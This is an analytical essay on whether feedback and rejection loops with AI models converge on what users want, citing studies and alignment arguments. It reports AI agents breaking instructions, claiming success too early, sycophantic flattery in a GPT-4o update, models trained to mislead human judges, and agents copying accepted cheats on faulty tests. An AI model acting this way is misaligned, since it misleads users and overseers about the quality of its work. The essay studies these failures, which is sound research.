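The students' comments are more informative about the third premise than the failure rates are. One student stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting", but someone reading only the transcript could mistake that silence for satisfaction. Another sent 16 follow-ups and noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, yet rated the conversation 4 out of 5, which a producer that learned from the rating would count as a success.

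### Doubting an answer that may be right

Experiments can fix the number of turns in advance, so that a bad answer doesn't lengthen the conversation. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) did this in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, using scripted prompts in place of users. Four models each went through 12 turns on problems in mathematics, coding and generating ideas. Some prompts were vague, such as "This code can be better. Improve it", while others asked for something specific, such as more detail on each step.

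In mathematics, later turns helped most when the prompt asked for more detail on each step. Llama 3.1 8B started at about 7% correct. After 12 turns it reached about 82% when the prompts asked it to elaborate, but only 34% when they asked it to "improve" the solution and at most 22% when they asked for an alternative method. In coding, the better models did best on the first turn, and their success rate often fell to almost zero by the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, started at 90% with prompts that asked for faster code.

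Two features of the experiment make the coding result look worse than it would in ordinary use. After the first turn, the models received only their own previous output, without the original task. The script also asked for an improvement whether or not the code was right, so for a model that was right 90% of the time, 90% of the first complaints about correctness would have been mistaken. The experiment therefore shows how badly repeated correction can go when every output is rejected.

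Javaji and colleagues also cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban and colleagues simulated conversations on six kinds of task. On average, models scored 39% lower over several turns than in a single turn, mainly because their results became less reliable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the users in this study were also simulated.

In conversation, "repair" is how people deal with a misunderstanding, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" or offering a correction. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how five models respond to repair. The models answered about 5,100 short mathematics problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed for an answer. A script then challenged every answer in three ways: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the specific answer was correct,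 or asking "Shouldn't it be 36?", a number that was always wrong for the problems with an answer.

The table shows what happened on the problems that had an answer. The ranges cover the three challenges.

| Model | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
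| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

The models that kept their right answers also tended to keep their wrong ones, and the one that corrected most of its mistakes also abandoned many right answers. None of them did well at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. All five models are now old, and the figures for corrections rest on few cases, since Claude got only about 50 of these problems wrong.

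A model that is usually right becomes less accurate if it gives in to every doubt. The DeepSeek model answered 95% of these problems correctly at first. When asked "Are you sure?" after every answer, it abandoned roughly 1,000 right answers and corrected fewer than 100 wrong ones. Real users would do less damage, because they are more likely to question an answer that is wrong. But a user who doubts a right answer can easily get such a model to abandon it.

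The problems with missing information resemble an incomplete request. On the first attempt, the models recognised only 18% to 45% of these problems as ones they couldn't answer definitively.

### Corrections in coding logs

Logs of coding agents show how real developers object. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public. A language model searched the logs and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Two experts agreed with the model's findings in 93% of a sample. An episode can fall into more than one category.

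| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work, such as claiming success too early | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

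In the argument for convergence, each rejection adds new information about the intent. This fits the second category well, as when an agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling and the developer wanted separate pages. But when an agent has broken an explicit instruction, the developer may only be repeating information the agent already had, as in the experiments where models failed to act on accurate critiques. That kind of rejection is evidence about the agent's reliability and may not rule out any more candidate intents.

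Tang and colleagues also report that 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back. The logs show a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and the outcome of the rest is unknown, so the 91.49% is not a success rate for pushback. The study also defined an episode by the developer's objection, so it was unlikely to find many problems that agents fixed before anyone complained. Within the same project, 52% of sessions that followed a session with an episode also had one, compared with 34% of those that followed a session without one.

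Developers don't voice all their rejections. In the SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues found that before saving their changes to the project, users left out or deleted almost 30% of the code the agents had written. An agent that learns only from the conversation would miss these rejections. An agent that also tracks which code was discarded could misread them, because developers may discard code that did exactly what they asked, for example after an experiment.

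When developers object, they often don't say what they want instead. *LiveAsset* examined 331 messages from SWE-chat that made a correction or clarification, and 135 of them pointed to a problem without stating the desired result. The paper's method infers the missing requirement by comparing the agent's work before and after each correction. However, the researchers tested the method on conversations with simulated users, whose feedback they modelled on these messages.

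In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) examine how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They built a simulator from recordings of 89 real coding sessions, including what each user wanted and what had made them object. Given the conversation up to some point, the simulator wrote the user's next message, and a language model rated how similar it was to the real one. The simulator scored 53 out of 100, the best of those they compared, and 45 when it had to write three messages in a row.

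In about half of its replays with new agents, the simulator asked for extra work that the real user never requested. An older simulator, which followed a script of the user's recorded messages, passively accepted what the agent did or just told it to continue at least once in 96% of replays. A loop may therefore seem to need too many rounds when tested with the first kind of simulator, and to converge too easily when tested with the second.

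### Reading the reaction

A system that learns from conversations first has to recognise which messages are rejections. Even the model that searched the coding logs often got this wrong. A second check discarded 46% of the episodes it had flagged, and when Tang and colleagues inspected a sample, they found cases in which the model had inferred dissatisfaction that the developer never expressed.

New requests are easy to mistake for complaints. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of photosynthesis and replies to the first draft, "Chlorophyll isn't blue. Could you compare it to a kitchen? And write me a poem about my cat." Only the first sentence corrects an error in the draft. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split such messages into parts and sort them by how they relate to the original task. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy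 the original request, and V(c) the subset that also satisfies the new remark c.

- If V(c) = V, every good answer already had to meet the remark, so it identifies a mistake. The colour of chlorophyll is an example.
- If V(c) is smaller than V but not empty, the remark expresses a further wish, such as the kitchen comparison.
- If the remark asks for something separate, contradicts the task or is too vague, the system learns nothing from it.

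The system then trains one component on the mistakes, to change its default behaviour, and another on the further wishes, which it applies only where they seem relevant. Without this separation, the producer might put kitchen comparisons into every explanation. But a language model classifies each part of the correction, which requires inferring what the original request already implied. If it misinterprets the request, it can also misclassify the correction.

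A clear rejection can still leave the producer unsure what to change. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant mistakenly records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., which excludes the right flight from the remaining candidates. The user will correctly reject every flight the assistant proposes, and the assistant may never find the right one.

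After a rejection, their method estimates how likely each earlier reading is to be wrong. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, then adds up the probabilities of those the reading rules out. Suppose the assistant has recorded a departure time and a preference for direct flights. Flights ruled out only by the time have a combined probability of 0.5, those ruled out only by the preference have 0.3, and those ruled out by both have 0.2. The time is wrong with probability 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2), and the preference with probability 0.5 (0.3 + 0.2). The assistant discards a reading that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about a doubtful one, and keeps the rest.

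In tests with deliberately inserted misreadings, this method ranked a wrong reading first in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. The probabilities depend on the assistant's assumptions about what users want and how often it misreads them.

When users respond with politeness, sarcasm or silence, the producer may not realise that they have rejected anything. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. It compared several judges, including the true outcome, the model itself and a separate model that classified simulated users' reactions as "yes", "no" or unclear.

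The first version of this reader gave the top score to "I guess that'll do", with more than 90% confidence. It made the same mistake with a user who warmly thanked the assistant for trying and then looked elsewhere. Real conversations contain few clear examples of such reactions, so a larger model wrote 4,728 practice reactions for the second version, including sarcastic, vague and politely unhappy ones. In a simulated online shop, the second version still scored conversations as successes when users politely gave up. On the first night, three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after training on those failures.

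The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, so the models did not learn from silence or vague replies. For two weeks, four of the five models that used it stayed close to the performance of models trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 these models had declined to the level of models that judged their own work.

Across 97 two-week runs, final results tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). A producer can therefore lose more from a few false acceptances than it gains by learning from every reaction.

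A user's reaction can mislead even when it is read correctly, if the user doesn't know what happened. In a simulated customer-service task, customers could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The system that read their reactions interpreted their thanks correctly, because they did believe the agent had helped, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures.

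## Wrong outputs that escape rejection

A user who overlooks some faults will sometimes accept a wrong output. How often this happens depends partly on whether the producer draws its next draft at random or training has shaped its drafts around what users accept.

### Redrawing until something passes

Suppose 5% of a producer's drafts are right. The user accepts every right draft but misses the fault in 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the user accepts all 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Of the 145 accepted drafts, 50 are right, or about 34%.

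More generally, let p be the share of drafts that are right, τ the chance that the user accepts a right draft, and f the chance that the user accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted drafts that are right is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

The number of drafts doesn't appear in this formula, so independent redraws can't raise the share. They only make it more likely that the user accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the chance of ending with a right output within N drafts is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the user accepts any one draft (14.5% in the example).

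| Drafts allowed | User accepts a right draft | User accepts a wrong draft | User accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 33.0% | 62.7% | 4.4% |

With 20 drafts, the user almost always accepts one, but it is wrong nearly twice as often as it is right. If the user missed only 1% of faults, 84% of accepted drafts would be right. If the user's miss rate stayed the same but half of all drafts were right, the share would be 91%. The producer can raise its share of right drafts during the loop only if it learns from each "no" instead of just redrawing.

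When some requests are harder than others, a draft accepted after several rejections is less likely to be right than one accepted immediately, though the user may feel more confident in it. Suppose half of a user's requests are like the one above, and the other half are easy, with 90% of drafts right. If the user accepts the first draft, it is right 90% of the time. If the user rejects two drafts and accepts the third, it is right only 39% of the time, because a request that has led to two rejections is probably a hard one.

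Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern when language models wrote short Python programs. Each model kept trying until a program passed a basic set of tests, and a much larger set then showed whether the program was right. One task was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One attempt also turned decimals into whole numbers. The basic tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

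The researchers gave one point for each right program and took points away for each wrong one that passed the checker. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. The models solved the easy problems early, so programs that passed later were more often wrong. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. The limit comes from the checker's errors, so it applies to newer models too.

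### Better producers and more judges

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they can be harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

This is compatible with the 2024 results, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If 90% of a strong model's programs are right and 30% of its wrong ones pass, then 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, then 85% of its accepted programs are right. But a user who learned to spot the weak model's mistakes may overestimate how many of the strong model's mistakes they will notice.

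Stricter standards can compensate for this when the checker gives a score. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score outputs, to compare wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar adjusted the pass marks so that both models' right answers passed equally often, only 9 did, about as many as would be expected by chance. This adjustment isn't possible with a test that only passes or fails a program.

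A second judge helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In the opening example, two independent judges who each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1%, raising the share of right outputs from 34% to 84%. If the second judge misses the same faults as the first, the share stays at 34%.

Language models used as judges often share their mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of just one hardly changed the final success rate. On the science questions in GPQA, however, a majority of nine accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, this raised success by 4.8 percentage points.

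According to Iyengar, majority voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are right exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Across all the MATH-500 answers, a majority vote over nine judgements multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right ones by 1.026.

Judges can catch many more wrong outputs when they consider one suspected fault at a time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of checking solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Both used 16 votes and aimed to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. When judges voted on whole solutions, they caught none of the 58 wrong ones. Even a unanimous vote wasn't enough to reject a solution, because some valid solutions in the data used to set the threshold had also received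 16 votes against them. When judges voted separately on each proposed error, they caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones.

### When acceptance shapes the producer

Redrawing leaves f unchanged, but training on acceptances can raise it. The argument for convergence rules this out with its fourth premise, which is that nothing selects the producer for making faults that go unnoticed.

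In the opening example, 5% of drafts are right, 9.5% have a fault that the user misses, and 85.5% have a fault that the user notices. Suppose each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of draft by how often the user accepts it. The drafts with faults that the user notices disappear, while the other two kinds stay in the same ratio to each other. In the end, 34% of drafts are right and 66% have faults that the user misses.

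This training has helped a great deal, raising the share of right drafts from 5% to 34%. But the user now accepts every draft, including the wrong ones, so f has risen from 10% to 100% even though the user is as careful as before. Because the rejections have stopped, the loop appears to have converged.

The outcome is worse if hidden faults make a draft more appealing. Suppose the user rejects 10% of right drafts but accepts every draft with a hidden fault, perhaps because those drafts sound more confident. Each round then reduces the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones by a tenth. After 20 rounds, only 6% of drafts are right.

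Real training is more complicated than this. As the three-token example showed, where a penalty moves probability also depends on what the model already favours. Developers can add other signals too, such as problems with known answers, which favour correct drafts over ones that only look correct.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this selection to an extreme. He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user wants to get their mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user specifies the goal as a greater distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the specified goal.

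The device also has a "regret button" for rejecting outcomes. If the user presses it, the device almost always resets time, so the remaining outcomes are mostly ones in which nobody presses the button. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. The button was supposed to select outcomes that the user doesn't regret, but it also selects outcomes in which the user can't press it.

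If the user instead rules out explosions in advance, the mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Adding more exclusions leads to other failures, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, other people and much else that the goal leaves out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The Outcome Pump is not biased toward ordinary rescues, whereas a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. A language model resembles the rescuer in this respect, because it learned from human writing and tends to propose the kinds of things people would. The thought experiment therefore applies most to systems in which strong optimization has weakened that tendency.

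### Nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, turns this story into a general argument. A system chooses the plan X that scores highest on some goal. People dislike X, so they penalize it and everything they think resembles it. The system may then choose X′, a very similar plan that falls just outside the penalty.

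In the article's example, the goal is human happiness, and the system starts by telling jokes and helping with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. When the programmers forbid this, it considers other drugs, then other ways of getting people to take drugs. Each prohibition seems to work until the system becomes capable enough to find another plan.

Suppose three bad plans score higher on the goal than the best acceptable one, and each rejection removes one plan. Three rejections are then enough. If a more capable system can think of 3,000 such plans, the user may have to recognise each one as bad and reject it. Greater capability can therefore undo apparent convergence even if the goal hasn't changed.

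Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem.

- **The system searches for whatever satisfies a criterion.** If X scores well because it leads to some result, other plans that lead to the same result will also score well. This describes a coding agent that keeps trying until its tests pass better than it describes a chatbot asked to redraft a letter.
- **There are too many similar plans to list.** In noughts and crosses, a rule against the centre square works because no other square is almost the centre. Program code, business plans and written arguments usually have countless close variants.
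- **The system has no complete specification of what people value.** A chess program doesn't need endless corrections about which final positions count as wins, because the rules of chess already define them. A program that has to meet an exact word count is in a similar position, but most requests to a rejection loop aren't.

The article also describes companies that respond to a new law by switching to something almost identical that remains legal. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s, is a more direct example. It found an advantage in swapping damaged warships with ships held in reserve, so the organisers made such swaps slower. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the rest of the fleet less agile.

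### Learning from prohibitions

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in a comment on the article that adding penalties to a badly chosen goal is hopeless. But he doubts that sensible developers would build systems this way, and he thinks the argument is mainly a reason not to give a system an explicit goal to maximize. The article's author replies that systems designed around human approval will probably also end up searching for whatever scores best.

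Another reply is that a system can learn from prohibitions instead of only obeying them. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, it could work out that its owner doesn't want it to break vases, or perhaps to damage their belongings at all. It doesn't need a separate rule for every colour. One rejection would then rule out many similar plans, including some nobody had thought of.

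Whether this works depends on the prior. The three complaints also fit the rule "don't break a vase when the owner will find out". A robot that learned this rule would receive no further complaints, so rejection couldn't correct it. Arbital also questions whether a limited set of examples can cover the many aspects of human values. The robot may learn about vases and belongings but nothing about privacy, for example.

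The article suggests using conservative categories. The system would stay within kinds of plans that people have actively approved, rather than allowing everything they haven't forbidden. A new kind of plan would need approval before the system could use it, so the user's silence would block the plan instead of allowing it. However, the system would miss good plans unlike anything approved so far. And if the user has accepted a plan with a hidden fault, the approved category contains that fault too.

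### Do language models already know what people value?

The nearest-unblocked argument is weaker if a system can already tell good plans from bad ones. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4 was well on the way to this, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of following their words literally. Barnett expected that developers could ask its successors whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Such a model would reject the exploding building without a special rule against it.

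Barnett claims that writing down what people value has turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replies below the post that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is making the system prefer those things. In 2024, he added a note to the Outcome Pump essay saying that it concerns how complex human values are, not whether an AI could understand them.

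Another commenter points out that a program could also phone a random stranger to ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the alignment problem. Others respond that the comparison is unfair because a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

Vojta Kovarik accepts that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether they still will under much stronger optimization or will end up just maximizing approval. This question matters most for the fourth premise. A model that judges as well as an ordinary person may also miss the faults an ordinary person would miss, and a producer trained to satisfy it would be rewarded for those faults. In Iyengar's data, when one of the eight judges assessed a wrong mathematics answer once, it accepted the answer about half the time. Those judges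 were weaker than today's models, but a producer trained to satisfy a better judge is likely to be stronger too.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT provides a well-documented case of approval favouring the wrong behaviour. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

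The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated their effect.

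Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

Within about two days of the full release, OpenAI had seen enough to start reversing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, far more than any test before release could include. So the wider rollout led to a correction, but only after many people had used the model.

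In this episode, it also mattered whose rejections counted. Many users who gave a thumbs-up probably got what they wanted at that moment, but OpenAI judged the same answers against its own written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and against users' longer-term interests. It has since said it will block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

### Training that misleads evaluators

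An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach models to mislead the people who judge them. RLHF trains a model to write outputs that people would rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, the training usually relies on an automatic substitute.

The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used two substitutes for the questions, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on ratings for this task. For the programs, the substitute was whether the code passed two simple tests. People then judged whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct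 judgements.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The judges hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. When Wen and colleagues trained models to give correct outputs instead of highly rated ones, accuracy rose and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

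Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented at a 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three experiments, repeated it, and found no evidence for the original claim.

This weakens the evidence that ordinary feedback training makes a model misleading. The original judges did accept more wrong outputs, so the study still shows that people can fail to notice when a model has adapted to a flawed signal. Chandna and colleagues say they don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the corrected experiment casts doubt on how readily a normal training run leads a model to do so.

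### How cheating spreads after a rejection

Even without further training, a producer can also adapt to what gets accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by breaking its instructions. The study consisted of 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents, most of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

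Telling agents what would count as success was enough to change their behaviour. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when nobody's work was on record yet. When agents working alone read one extra sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

Seeing another agent cheat successfully had a larger effect. When the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

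Rejecting a cheat often did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label "accepted" may work as permission, and many agents cited it as their reason. The record also shows agents a method that passes the test, and a rejection doesn't remove that information. This suggests a risk for ordinary rejection loops that keep every rejected draft in the conversation, because a bare "no" leaves the draft there as an example. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

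A warning that explained the problem worked much better, as long as it came early. When one cheat was on the record without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent, who named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So this kind of copying isn't inevitable in capable models. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

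The experiments also gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat, because an honest agent could never pass all the tests. In most of them, the researcher planted the first cheat. In ordinary work, the right solution usually passes too, so agents have less reason to copy a wrong one. The agents' failures are still relevant to Barnett's argument, because they had the rule against cheating in plain English and many broke it when the record suggested that cheating would be accepted.

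Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In the opening example, an independent hidden check that catches 90% of the faults the user misses would raise the share of accepted outputs that are right from 34% to 84%. The other 16% would have faults that both the user and the check miss. If developers use the hidden check to decide which outputs to train on, it stops being an independent measure. The producer could learn to pass both checks every time, and neither would show how many of its outputs were still wrong.

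## Whether there is a fixed intent to find

The fifth premise of the argument for convergence is that the user's intent stays fixed, so that the user judges every output by the same rule. When someone asks a language model for a wedding speech, for example, their intent could be one of four kinds, and "convergence" means something different for each.

| The user's intent | Example | What convergence could mean |
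|---|---|---|
| Settled but hard to state | The user dislikes sentimental speeches and would recognise one, but can't describe the right tone | The producer identifies the intent, or at least writes only speeches that fit it |
| Discovered by seeing outputs | A draft mentions the bride's first marriage, and the user realises that this would upset her parents | The producer reaches what the user would have wanted after thinking of everything relevant |
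| Formed during the loop | The user could have come to want a funny speech or a solemn one, and the first draft happens to be funny | The drafts and the user's wishes come to agree, but another first draft might have led elsewhere |
| Changed by the producer | After ten ornate drafts, the user comes to think that speeches should be ornate | The rejections stop, partly because the user has moved towards the producer |

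A transcript could look the same in all four cases, with a few rejections followed by an acceptance. The cases differ in what would have happened if the user had seen other drafts. A user whose intent is settled, or only needs discovering, should end up wanting much the same speech whichever drafts they see. If the intent forms during the loop, or the producer changes it, the drafts help to determine what the user wants.

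### Misfits and "I'll know it when I see it"

In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), the architect Christopher Alexander made rejection central to design. A designer has to suit a form, such as a house, to a context that nobody can describe completely. Alexander thought people notice a misfit, a particular way the form fails to suit its context, more readily than they notice good fit. In a passage that Dreamsongs' *CA Retrospective* quotes, his example is a man wearing eighteenth-century dress today. People see at once that his clothes are odd, but they wouldn't notice ordinary ones.

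Alexander therefore defined good fit as the absence of misfits. *"Notes on the Synthesis of Form" by Christopher Alexander* (Nemo's Library, 2009) summarises the definition as a finite set of yes/no variables, one for each potential misfit, all equal to 0. If there are 20 potential misfits and the designer can correct each one without causing another, a user who points them out one at a time will have a good design after at most 20 corrections.

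The idea appealed to computer scientists, and Peter Naur cited the book at a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, according to Dreamsongs. Software developers later used the name IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it", for users who can specify only by rejecting. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, recalls a time when requirements came before design and programming, and lists IKIWISI among the newer developments that complicated this. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, explains that the phrase worries business analysts because it suggests that developers will have to guess, hear that the result isn't right, and guess again.

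Steadman, who criticised Alexander's method in a 1979 book, finds the method paradoxical. The designer has to list the misfits before there is a form, but can't judge whether something will be a misfit without a fairly clear idea of the form. A rejection loop avoids this problem because the user sees a form first. But the list of misfits may then depend on which forms the user has seen, and if the list keeps growing, the limit of 20 corrections no longer holds.

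### Choices and prices that disagree

If people's preferences were fixed, two ways of asking about the same options should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had about the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

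First, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safer bet in 51% of pairs but put the higher price on it in only 12%. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

These bets were imaginary, but the pattern also appeared when 14 students played for real money. They chose the safer bet in 57% of pairs but priced it higher in 30%, although the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who chose the safer bet all three times. Each time, he priced it at 400 points and the riskier bet between 500 and 650.

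Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people who choose have no such starting point. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when people seem to work it out in response to a question instead of consulting one they already had. The differences some studies found between choosing and rejecting may have a similar cause.

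Answers of this kind can contradict each other in a rejection loop. Suppose a student would sell the safer bet for $4 and the riskier one for $7, but would rather play the safer one. If offered $5 for either bet, the student accepts the offer for the safer one and rejects it for the riskier one. Those two answers put the riskier bet above $5 and the safer one below it, so no single ranking fits both answers and the student's preference for playing the safer bet.

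### Coherent arbitrariness

Constructed preferences can also look orderly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed six products to 55 business students. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered $56.

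Even so, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The first answer is partly arbitrary, but later answers are consistent with it, so they all look as if they came from a stable preference.

Experience didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, students listened to an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would hear it again, some for 10¢ and others for 50¢. They then set their own prices for hearing it over nine rounds. The average was 40¢ for students who started with 10¢ and 60¢ for those who started with 50¢, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

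In another experiment, students considered three starting prices, each with a different noise. One group saw 10¢, 50¢ and then 90¢, and the other saw them in reverse order. For the last noise, students who had started with 10¢ asked for 45¢ on average, and those who had started with 90¢ asked for 63¢. The first price therefore had more influence than the most recent one.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that another supposed failure to repeat them produced results entirely consistent with the original.

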